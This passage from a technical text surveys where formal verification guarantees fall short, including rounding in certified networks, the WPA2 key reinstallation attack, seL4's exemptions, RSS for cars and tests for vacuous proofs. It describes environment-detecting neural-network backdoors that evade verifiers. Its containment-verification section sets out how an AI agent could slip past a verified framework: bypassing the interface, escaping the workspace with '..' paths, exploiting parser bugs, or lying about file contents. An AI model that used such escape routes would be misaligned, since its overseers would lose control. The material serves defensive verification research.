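Rounding can also affect the program that computes the certificate. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified networks and images by looking for changes that just fit inside the certified distance. They succeeded in more than 50 per cent of cases on random linear classifiers and up to 15 per cent on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. These rates allow the size of the change to be rounded down. With a strict upper bound on the size, the rates were lower but still above zero, the rate that a valid certificate guarantees. Certifying a slightly smaller distance does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the data and the model. Some attacks still worked after Jin and colleagues subtracted 0.1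 from the distance.

### Networks that detect where they are running

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its results hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the network can produce on the machines where it runs. They proved that the methods behind leading verifiers can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, then built networks that exploit the difference.

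The simplest device is a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. This difference lets the neuron switch on a backdoor, hidden behaviour that somebody planted in the network. One such network labelled 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

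Other backdoors detect the order in which a computer adds numbers. On paper the order makes no difference, but with rounding it does: in 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order depends on the hardware, on the software library and even on the batch size, the number of images that the network processes at once. Szász and colleagues measured the accuracy of three such networks in eight set-ups, with two libraries, PyTorch and Flux:

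| Backdoor | Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order1 | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Order2 | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order2 | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Order3 | 1 or 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, for a total of ten. Every configuration detected Order1, but only four detected Order2, and none detected Order3 or the backdoor that depends on precision. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the networks themselves do not run in exact arithmetic.

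Order3 did not misbehave in any of the eight set-ups. Its detector adds 512 ones and 2²⁴, then subtracts 2²⁴. If the computer adds the numbers one at a time, 2²⁴ can come in any of 513 positions, and the backdoor opens only if it comes first or second. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should detect the backdoor anyway, because it is very hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use.

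A common verification method tracks upper and lower bounds through the network. It would be sound in practice if the computer always added in the same order and the verifier followed that order with the same precision and rounding. Many systems don't meet these conditions. *TAO* (2025) attributes variation in computed results to parallel sums whose order changes, software that merges several operations into one, and scheduling.

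### How much rounding matters in practice

These backdoors need an attacker who controls the network's weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect of rounding with and without such an attacker. He tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

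For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none at the distances people normally certify for these models, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. He then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding a million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the addition causes rounding errors that remain after the large numbers cancel.

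The alteration lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss cases. The certifier never checked the size of rounding errors, and the ordinary networks were safe at the usual distances only because those errors happened to be small.

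Murray's remedy is a certifier that bounds the rounding error and requires a correspondingly larger margin. It rejected every false certificate he had found. For handwritten digits, the share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified fell only from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent, and extra measurements before deployment raised it to 27.52 per cent. The new certificates still assume that the computer follows the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. This assumption is true more often than the one it replaces, but the certificates do not cover merged operations or code written for particular hardware.

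### Which mismatches testing can find

Testing works best when engineers know how the surroundings may misbehave and can reproduce it on demand. According to its documentation, UDP may deliver a packet twice, so a fuzzer can duplicate packets and a test can check the result. PK found all eight of the communication and disk bugs in this way. Testing numerical precision is just as simple, because it only requires running the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and comparing the answers.

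Tests find fewer bugs when the test machines differ from the machines in use. One of the libcrux bugs was Bhargavan's own. The library uses a special instruction on some Arm processors and has substitute code for those without it. His modern test machines all had the instruction, so they never ran the substitute, which was wrong. RustSec's *Incorrect calculation on aarch64* (2025) reports that the library computed wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures on the affected machines. One test on an older processor could have exposed the bug. Similarly, a team that tested Order2 only with batches of ten images would have seen nothing wrong in any of the four combinations of library and hardware.

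Failures that depend on scale are harder to find. PK's fuzzer did not detect the memory exhaustion in Verdi, which happens only when a server falls half a million requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues suggest measuring how memory use grows during tests and comparing it with what the engineers expect, which could reveal the problem before anything crashes.

Finding rare numerical failures requires a directed search. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish Murray's altered network from the original, since their accuracies differ by 0.07 percentage points. His program found the 24 false certificates by using the network's gradients to search for images that would change the label. Even if such a search finds no failures, some may still exist.

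Testing is weakest against an attacker who knows what the tests cover, because the attacker can choose a trigger that none of the test machines produces, as Order3 shows. The defender can instead fix the hardware, library version, batch size and order of operations, and verify the network for that configuration alone. The assumption then becomes a rule that the operators have to enforce, and the certificate no longer applies once somebody upgrades the library.

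## Exemptions written into the claim

A proof can mislead people even when all its assumptions are true, if the dangerous event is an exemption, meaning something the claim doesn't cover. For example, the corridor robot's guarantee is only that nobody touches the robot while it is moving. The theorem is still true if a parcel slides off the robot and breaks somebody's toe.

Engineers sometimes state an exemption explicitly. In other cases the model cannot represent the exempted event, or the safety condition refers to a variable that nothing in the program changes. Readers can find a stated exemption by reading the claim carefully, but they have to think of the missing event themselves to find an unstated one.

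### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

WPA2 is a protocol that encrypts traffic on Wi-Fi networks. When a client, such as a phone, joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, such as a home router:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The client replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now compute an encryption key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, such as one derived from the password.
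3. The access point confirms that it has the key. The client then installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.
4. The client acknowledges message 3, and the access point installs the key too.

The client encrypts each packet with a keystream, a string of bits that it computes from the key and the packet's number. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the client flips the corresponding bit of data. Packet numbers count up from a fixed starting value, so the same keystream should never occur twice.

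In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to make a client install the same key twice. An attacker within radio range blocks message 4, so the access point treats message 3 as lost and resends it. The client then reinstalls the key, which resets the packet number, and the next packets reuse old keystreams. Suppose a keystream begins 1011 and the attacker knows that the first packet encrypted with it began 0110. The client sent those bits as 1101, so the attacker can work out the keystream by comparing the two. If a later packet with the same keystream begins 0111 when sent, the attacker flips the bits where the keystream has a 1 and reads 1100.

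The attack surprised people because both parts of the protocol had security proofs. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) had analysed the handshake, proving each section of the protocol separately. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2017) summarizes the result as showing that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays messages. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that no packet number repeats under the same key.

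*Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) explains that the flaw lay in how the two parts interact. The handshake proof covered the secrecy of the key and the identity of both sides, but its model did not include installing the key. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat, but nobody had proved that the handshake would ensure this, so in assume-guarantee terms the assumption had no matching guarantee.

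Everything that He and colleagues proved remains true during the attack. The attacker doesn't learn the negotiated key and can't impersonate either side in the handshake. But these guarantees may do little to protect a user. Green reports that after a repeated message 3, phones with Android 6 install a key made up entirely of zeros, so they no longer use the negotiated key, although it is still secret.

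The verification company Galois defended the proofs in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, which describes the omission as intentional because every security proof leaves some things out. An expert reading the theorem could have seen that it did not mention installation. But Galois also criticizes researchers who write in their abstracts that they "have proved this protocol secure", since readers may then believe the proof covers more than it does.

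Green puts more of the blame on IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the Wi-Fi standard. IEEE wrote the standard in closed meetings, made it hard for outside researchers to obtain, and gave no formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode. Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading code for another paper, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

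The proofs still had some value. Researchers could use them to rule out parts of the protocol when searching for flaws, and vendors could repair the flaw without changing the handshake's messages, by making sure that a client installs each key only once. This was hard to ensure, however. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the official countermeasure for group keys, which protect broadcasts to all clients. They let a client install a new group key and then used messages from a power-saving feature to make it reinstall an older one.

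No proof covered key installation until Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020). *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* models the handshakes, the encryption and the power-saving feature together, and allows the attacker to exploit repeated packet numbers. Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the known attacks. With certain countermeasures in place, the paper proves that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Reproducing the attacks makes this proof more credible, because it confirms that the model can represent the event that the earlier proofs left out.

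### The exclusions that seL4's developers list

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers stated their exemptions from the start. In the paper that announced the proof, Klein and colleagues (2009) wrote that they assumed the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware, and added: "we prove everything else".

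The seL4 project now publishes a longer list of assumptions and explains what each one means for users. According to its *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly. It also assumes that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel, so the proof applies only if someone also verifies that driver. Other drivers cannot break the kernel's security, but on some processors a driver can halt the system by writing to a read-only hardware register. Someone has to verify that driver too, or put a verified component in front of the hardware to check the driver's writes.

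The most unusual exemption concerns timing. One of seL4's proofs shows that programs cannot learn each other's secrets without authorization, assuming that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. seL4's developers write, "We know this not to be the case." For example, a program may be able to work out what another has been doing by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. The model contains no clock times, so the theorem is valid but covers only leaks through stored data. The exemption affects only confidentiality, not the proofs that the kernel follows its specification and that programs cannot alter each other's data.

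Anyone with the technical background to use seL4 can read this list and decide which items matter. A company that worries about timing attacks knows it needs another defence, and an auditor can focus on a few hundred lines of assembly instead of the whole kernel. The developers can also shorten the list. On some processors, for example, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the source code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

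seL4's record suggests that the list of exemptions covers the parts of the system where defects occur. Its developers report no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers are reporting on their own product, but the pattern matches what Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems.

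### Cars that never cause an accident

A self-driving car's safety also depends on other drivers, whose behaviour no designer can verify. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, therefore prove a narrower claim. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, which leaves out accidents that other drivers cause. They point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it, and that avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the parking lot.

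The simplest rule in RSS tells a car how far to stay behind the car in front. The minimum distance is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while it responds and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

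Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 s, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels up to 21 m and reaches up to 22 m/s. It then needs up to 60.5 m to stop, while the front car can stop in 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that a car will never hit the car in front if it begins its response as soon as the gap becomes too small.

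If the front car has better brakes and slows at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25. A rear car that responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule permits then runs into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident", and that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake.

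A larger value of B would cover more real cars but require longer gaps. In the example, an unlimited B raises the distance to 81.5 m, because the rear car must then treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. If all cars kept such distances, traffic could not flow normally, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values. More verification could remove the exemptions in WPA2 and seL4, but not this one, because somebody has to decide how much bad driving a careful car should allow for.

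That decision also affects who is to blame. In RSS, a car that fails to respond properly to a dangerous situation is responsible for the accident that follows. A rear car that obeyed the rule but hit a car that braked unusually hard would not count as the cause, so the claim that RSS cars never cause accidents would still hold even though the passengers were hurt.

The paper states all this, but a reader of the press coverage could easily miss it. Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents* describes a state in which the car cannot cause an accident "no matter what action is taken" by other vehicles. The description is defensible if "cause" has its technical meaning in RSS, but most readers would take it to mean that the car is safe whatever other drivers do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also write "no matter what" when they informally introduce the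 safe distance, just before the definition that sets the limits on braking.

The proof gives assurance that testing could not, but it covers only the car's decisions and assumes that the hardware and software run without errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours through road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would require starting again.

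Engineers have since begun to standardize the assumptions. IEEE standard 2846 defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of such models have to consider. A companion guide (IEEE, 2024) describes how to choose and validate values for the assumptions. Together, they make the exemption public and give outsiders specific assumptions to compare with data on real braking.

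### A framework that limits what an AI can do

In all these cases the proof leaves out part of the system's surroundings. Royce Moon and Lav Varshney's *Containment Verification* (2026) goes further and leaves out the AI itself. It verifies the framework around an AI agent, which is the ordinary software that receives and carries out the AI's decisions, for instance by reading a file or calling a tool. The proof assumes nothing about what the AI wants or how it was trained.

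The proof models the AI using havoc, a standard device in program verification. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it represents the AI as a procedure with no body that returns a value of a fixed type, Action. The proof specifies nothing else about the procedure, so the verifier has to prove the framework safe for every possible value. The result therefore covers any AI, however hostile or clever, as long as it acts only by choosing a value of this type.

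The theorem relates two models of the framework, a simple, abstract one and one that describes in more detail how the framework operates. Dafny proves that each step of the abstract model obeys a safety policy for any sequence of actions. It also proves that every step of the detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding external event, and that if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one. Any run of the detailed model therefore matches, step by step from the start, a run of the abstract model with the same actions, so the detailed model always obeys the policy.

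Moon and Varshney need a condition they call effect exclusivity to carry this result over to a running system. Every effect the AI can have on the outside world must pass through the framework's interface and appear in the model as an event. If that is true, every external effect obeys the policy.

The method was applied to PocketFlow, a very small framework whose verified version allows agents four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. If the AI asks for a file outside the workspace, the framework refuses regardless of the reason for the request, and the model records an event with no external effect.

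Moon and Varshney state the main exemptions at length. Their theorem does not cover effects that bypass the interface, such as direct network access or an operating system bug, and they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to limit these effects. The theorem also does not cover the content of what the AI writes, so an agent that reads only permitted files can still lie about what they contain. Finally, the protection depends on how narrow the available actions are. If an approved tool runs any command it receives, the policy permits the call without restricting the command.

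The policy is part of the trusted base, so a mistake in it becomes an undeclared exemption. The PocketFlow theorem states the file rule as a condition that each path starts with the name of the workspace folder. On many systems ".." means "go up one folder", so the path /work/../secrets starts with /work but leads outside it. Unless the software simplifies paths before comparing them, reading that file satisfies the formal policy but violates the intended one.

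### A safety condition about an empty list

Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which language models write the formal models, and this produced a less visible exemption. The pipeline starts from a prewritten template that lists the variables a safety condition may mention. Normally, an information barrier hides the framework's code from the language model while it derives the safety condition. Otherwise, the language model might present a description of what the code does as a requirement, which the code would automatically satisfy. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline without the barrier.

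Each specification had to pass three gates before the final verification:

- **Resolution:** Dafny can read the specification and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** The pipeline removes nearly all the content of the proof, leaving only a basic requirement that the data be well formed. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- **Discrimination:** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and verification must again fail.

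The vacuity and discrimination gates alter only the proof file and leave the main theorem unchanged.

Moon and Varshney carried out four runs on two workflows, one in which an agent reads files and one in which an agent looks up documents to help it answer questions. All the specifications passed all the gates, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. The runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more tokens than those with it, because the language model also had to read the code.

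For the file-reading workflow, the template already had the right variables, and the two modes produced nearly the same specification. The document workflow's code adds a document to a list called docs_read only if the document is on an approved list, allowed_docs, and the template contained neither variable. The closest match was tool_calls, a list of the tools the agent has called, with its own approved list, allowed_tools.

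With the barrier in place, the language model used tool_calls instead of the list of documents. Its specification adds an entry whenever the agent reads a document and requires the entry to be on the approved list. The names are misleading, but the condition still restricts which documents the agent may read.

Without the barrier, the language model had information showing that documents were not tool calls. It wrote a specification in which tool_calls never changes, with a comment that this workflow has no approved list of tools. The safety condition still required every entry in tool_calls to be on the approved list. Since tool_calls is always empty, the condition is vacuously true whatever documents the agent reads, as in the circuit that never receives a request. The list of file reads also never changes, because the workflow has no file-reading step, so the verifier had only the limit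 on the number of steps to check.

The workflow's code checks the approved list, and Moon and Varshney do not report that the agent read a forbidden document. But if a programmer deleted that check, the safety condition about tool_calls would still be true, and a user who saw a verified "allowlist" property would have no warning.

All the gates passed because they test a different part of the proof. The proof also has to show, for example, that the length of the recorded history equals the number of steps taken. When the vacuity gate removes the content of the proof, that part fails, so the specification passes the gate. Because the gate tests the proof as a whole, it missed the fault in one condition. A person could have found the fault by reading the specification and checking whether any step adds to tool_calls. Moon and Varshney noticed it when they compared the two modes, which most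 users of such a pipeline would have no reason to do.

Moon and Varshney propose fixing this with a "template-fitness" check before the final verification. For each safety condition about a list, the check would require that the list has an entry in at least one reachable state of the model. This would have caught the empty tool_calls. It would also flag the empty list of file reads, which is harmless here, so someone would still have to decide which empty lists matter. A list with one entry would pass even if the model left out most of the documents that the agent reads. They also suggest generating a new template for each workflow from its interface, so that the variables fit from the start.

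### Whether ordinary code is easier to audit

Moon and Varshney argue that such exemptions are preferable to the assumptions behind other AI safety methods, nearly all of which depend on what a model has learned. They cite experiments in which models kept hidden behaviours through safety training, a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer, and monitoring made attacks by an AI less successful but did not eliminate them. They expect assumptions about what a model has learned to become harder to check as models improve. They assume instead that the formal description matches the software that runs, and engineers can examine that software line by line, trace a mismatch and correct it.

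The empty list supports part of this argument, because once somebody looked, the fault was visible in two lines of the specification and the remedy was clear. Nobody can inspect a neural network for a bad value in that way. PocketFlow is also small enough for one person to read in full.

The argument is weaker for the software beneath a verified framework, which usually includes a kernel like Linux. Moon and Varshney themselves mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let users gain privileges they should not have. It went undiscovered for nearly a decade although anyone could read the code, so being able to audit code is no evidence that anybody has found its faults.

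They also write that their assumption does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every possible choice of action. But the AI may be able to break effect exclusivity by its own actions, much as the robot broke an assumption by keeping the door shut. For example, the parser that turns the AI's text into a typed action lies outside the proof, and it has to process whatever the AI writes. If the parser has an exploitable bug, a more capable AI is more likely to find it.

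An engineer can reduce this risk by keeping the parser simple and the list of actions short, though this makes the agent less useful. The proof is manageable because PocketFlow has four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tested whether the method works for commercial frameworks with dozens of kinds.

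## Tests for bad assumptions before a proof is trusted

Engineers have several automatic tests for faulty assumptions, and each detects some faults and misses others. They all run on the verification files, so a team can use them before anybody relies on the proof.

### Deriving a contradiction

The easiest test is for the engineer to have the tool try to prove "false" from the assumptions alone. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, and any proof based on all of them is worthless. Otherwise, the tool can usually return a run that satisfies them all. In the corridor example, this test would expose the conflict between the 1.5 m/s limit and the courier who always moves at 2 m/s or more.

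The test would not detect the conflict between the three assumptions about the bus, because they still allow runs without requests. Cadence, a company that sells verification software, gives an example of a single constraint with this effect. Whenever a signal a is on, the constraint requires it to stay on for the next one to five steps and then turn off. The constraint is consistent, because a can stay off forever. But if a turns on at step 0, it must also be on at step 1, which triggers the constraint again, and so on, so a can never turn off. The constraint triggered at step 0 also requires a to be off at some point by step 6, so the run cannot get past step 5. Cadence's tool has a simulation mode that stops at such a conflict and prints a report.

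In software, assumptions may conflict at only one point in a program. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny. The function Find is supposed to search a list for a value between two positions. Its code hasn't been written yet, so the verifier assumes that its contract holds. Under the contract, the result lies strictly between the two positions, and the list holds the wanted value there. The program then calls Find with positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between them, so after this call the verifier can prove anything. It accepts the claim that a list containing only 42 and 43 has 45 at the position found.

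Several verification tools offer "smoke testing", which tries to prove "false" at many points in the program. If a proof succeeds, either the assumptions conflict at that point or no run reaches it, and a person has to find out which.

### Replacing parts of the property

The next test checks whether a property already shown to hold in a model is vacuous. Let φ be the property, M the model and ψ a part of φ. ψ does not affect φ in M if M still satisfies φ no matter which formula replaces ψ. The property is vacuous in M if at least one of its parts does not affect it.

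Taken literally, this definition requires infinitely many checks. A theorem reduces them to one for each part, using the part's polarity. A part has positive polarity if it is inside an even number of negations, and negative polarity if the number is odd. Since α → β is short for ¬α ∨ β, the "if" part of a simple conditional is negative and the "then" part is positive. For a part ψ that occurs once in φ, the theorem states that ψ does not affect φ exactly when M satisfies the formula obtained by

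- replacing ψ with "false", if ψ is positive;
- replacing ψ with "true", if ψ is negative.

The theorem holds because making a positive part of a formula true less often can never make the formula easier to satisfy. Replacing that part with "false", which is never true, therefore gives the hardest version, and if M satisfies that version, it satisfies all the others. For a negative part, the hardest replacement is "true".

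Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, apply the method to G(req → F ready), which means that every request is eventually followed by a "ready" signal:

| Part | Polarity | Replacement | New formula | If the new formula also passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ready | positive | false | G ¬req | no request ever arrives |
| req | negative | true | G F ready | "ready" keeps coming on, with or without requests |

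The test therefore takes two extra model-checking runs. *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* (Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, 2007) uses a simpler version as its baseline. That version replaces each signal with "true" and then with "false", which takes four extra runs. Two of the four are unnecessary, because G(false → F ready) and G(req → F true) hold in every system. In both versions, the number of runs grows with the length of the property.

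Testing every signal separately can reveal faults that a coarser test misses. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi examined a circuit that multiplies numbers. One property stated that if an operation starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid. An earlier method from IBM's researchers, which replaces only one part of each formula, found no problem. Purandare and Somenzi tried 24 replacements, and the property still passed with 20 of them. Examining these, they found that the model of the environment never set the circuit's "start" input, and that an overflow could make the highest bit of the exponent wrong. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so the property could be stronger. Their algorithm checks a formula and all its replacements in a single pass and takes very little extra time in practice.

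The theorem does not apply if a part occurs several times with different polarities. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, add that an irrelevant change to the model, such as an extra signal that the property never mentions, can alter the result of the replacement test. They propose a definition of vacuity without these defects. Checking it generally takes much more computation, but for properties that must hold on every run, it is no harder than ordinary model checking.

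In reactive synthesis there is no model M yet, so the specification has to be tested alone. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* adapts the theory of vacuity to this case. A simple version of the test is to search for a run that violates one condition and satisfies all the others. If no such run exists, the condition already follows from the others and adds nothing, which may mean that its author intended something else. Maoz and Shalom detect vacuity with searches of this kind and found it to be common in benchmark GR(1) specifications. Their tool also reports a "vacuity core", which locates the cause. They found that deleting the vacuous conditions can make synthesis much faster.

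### Checking the environment without the system

A vacuity warning doesn't show whether the fault is in the environment or the system. For example, a circuit may never receive requests because of a constraint on its inputs, or because its own logic blocks them. Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, in *Finding Environment Guarantees*, describe a test for the first case:

1. Divide the model's variables into those that the system controls and those that the environment controls.
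2. Delete the rules for the system's variables, so that they can take any value at any step.
3. Check the property on what remains.

If the property still holds when the system is unrestricted, the environment alone guarantees it, and any other system would pass too. The test is exact for properties that must hold on every run, because the unrestricted system can do everything any real system could. The well-separation test also lets the system make any move, but it checks whether the system can break the assumptions.

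Chechik and colleagues tried it on a published model of TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. They treated the pilot's own aircraft as the system and the other aircraft as the environment. All four properties they tabulated hold in the full model:

| Property | Holds with the environment alone | Time, full model | Time, environment alone |
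|---|---|---|---|
| The same situation always produces the same advice | yes | 20.6 s | 3.8 s |
| Advice to climb faster is never followed at once by advice to descend faster | yes | 20.8 s | 3.8 s |
| The other aircraft cannot switch from climbing to descending unnoticed | yes | 27.8 s | 3.9 s |
| The system calculates the strength of the manoeuvre consistently | no | 40.7 s | 6.1 s |

The first two proofs therefore provide no evidence about the logic that chooses the advice. Chechik and colleagues concluded that the model's builders had apparently removed much of that logic while simplifying the model. The "if" part of the third property can never be true, because in this model the environment's variables cannot change without the system evaluating them. These faults are in a research model and do not show that the equipment in real aircraft is defective.

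An ordinary vacuity check gave a warning about the fourth property, which does depend on the system, but the environment test gave no such false alarm. The environment test also took less than a fifth as long as the full check in every case, so Chechik and colleagues suggest running it first.

The test would expose the assumption that nobody comes within 5 m of a moving robot, because under that assumption the guarantee would hold for any controller. But it detects only assumptions that imply the guarantee by themselves. It would miss the constraint that limited packets to 127 bytes, because a circuit that recorded the lengths of those packets wrongly would still fail verification.

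### Listing what the proof used

Many verification tools prove a claim by contradiction. They give a solver the assumptions, the program and the negation of the claim, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all of them. If no such values exist, the claim holds under the assumptions. The solver can then return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of these statements that no values can satisfy. The proof does not use the statements outside the core.

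For the robot with the 5 m rule, a core would need only three statements: everyone is more than 5 m from the robot while it moves, touching it means being at distance zero, and somebody touches it while it moves. The core would not include the braking power, the reaction time or the range of the sensor, which should worry anyone who thought the proof depended on the brakes.

Tomb and Joshi, who work at Amazon, built this test into Dafny. Their software attaches a label to each statement, and the solver returns the labels in the core. A missing label has a different meaning for each kind of statement:

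- If an assertion is missing, the verifier proved it from contradictory assumptions, or no run reaches it.
- If an assumption is missing, this proof does not need it.
- If a line of the program is missing, either no run reaches it or the specification does not restrict what it does.

In the Find example, Dafny now warns that it proved the claim about 45 "using contradictory assumptions". A second example is binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The specification requires the list to be sorted but guarantees only that the program never reads outside it. Dafny reports the sorting requirement as unnecessary, because this guarantee also holds for unsorted lists. The lines that return the result are also missing from the core, so the program could return any number and still pass.

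Tomb and Joshi ran the test on four code bases with 22,792 proof goals in total. The average time per goal rose by 20 to 73 per cent, mostly because of a few very hard proofs; the median changed by at most 6 per cent. The labels also made some proofs less stable, with the verifier failing on 28 goals, compared with 6 without the labels.

The new test gave 707 warnings, of which 537 were about unnecessary assumptions or assertions. The most serious finding was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every proof, which was discovered through 69 warnings in one project. Dafny's developers have since corrected it. At least 31 warnings concerned deliberate proofs by contradiction, and programmers can now mark these to silence the warning. Smoke testing ran properly on only one of the four projects, where it took longer than the new test and gave 2,897 warnings, compared with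 78.

An unsatisfiable core is not always as small as possible, so it may include a statement that isn't needed, and the test can then miss a fault. A smaller set of assumptions can also reduce engineers' work, because nobody has to justify the assumptions they remove. *Designers Work Less with Quality Formal Equivalence Checking* describes an algorithm that finds a minimal set of assumptions, and how the algorithm was used in a large microprocessor project at Intel.

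### Changing the program or the specification on purpose

Mutation testing makes a small change to the system or its specification and repeats the proof. Ball and Kupferman distinguish these two versions in *Vacuity in Testing*. If the original system satisfies an altered specification, the altered part may have been irrelevant. If an altered system satisfies the original specification, the specification does not cover the part of the system that changed. Fonseca and colleagues used the second version when they disabled a feature of IronFleet and found that the proof still passed.

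*MutDafny* (2025) automates the second version for Dafny. It inserts faults into a program and reports those that the verifier accepts. In the binary search, one such fault would be always returning position 0. An accepted change is only a hint, because some changes are harmless. For example, a binary search that looks a third of the way along instead of halfway is slower but still correct.

*IronSpec* (2024) tests a specification by altering it, running automatic sanity checks, and having engineers write small proofs to test what it means. Its developers evaluated it on 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten specification bugs, including at least one in each of the six systems. This is strong evidence that verified software often has faulty specifications, although six systems are too few to estimate a rate.

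An engineer can also alter an assumption to measure how much margin the proof has. In the corridor example, the engineer could raise the assumed limit on people's speed step by step until reaching the threshold of 2 m/s, then compare that threshold with walking speeds measured in the building. Each change requires another run of the verifier, so this test takes a lot of computation for large systems.

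### Finding the conflict among 1,000 constraints

When a test shows that the constraints exclude something important, somebody has to find the ones responsible. Siemens recommends a halving method that Anshul Jain of Oski Technology described in Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs*:

1. Remove all the constraints and run the tool. If a property is still vacuous, repair the property or the design first.
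2. Restore all the constraints and run the tool again. If a property becomes vacuous now, the constraints are probably to blame.
3. Keep only half of the constraints. If the property is still vacuous, that half contains the culprit. If not, try the other half.
4. Divide the guilty half again, and continue until one constraint is left.

Ten halvings are enough to reduce 1,000 constraints to one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Siemens gives 15 runs as the worst case when a single constraint causes the problem, because the method sometimes requires testing both halves. Removing the constraints one at a time could take 1,000 runs.

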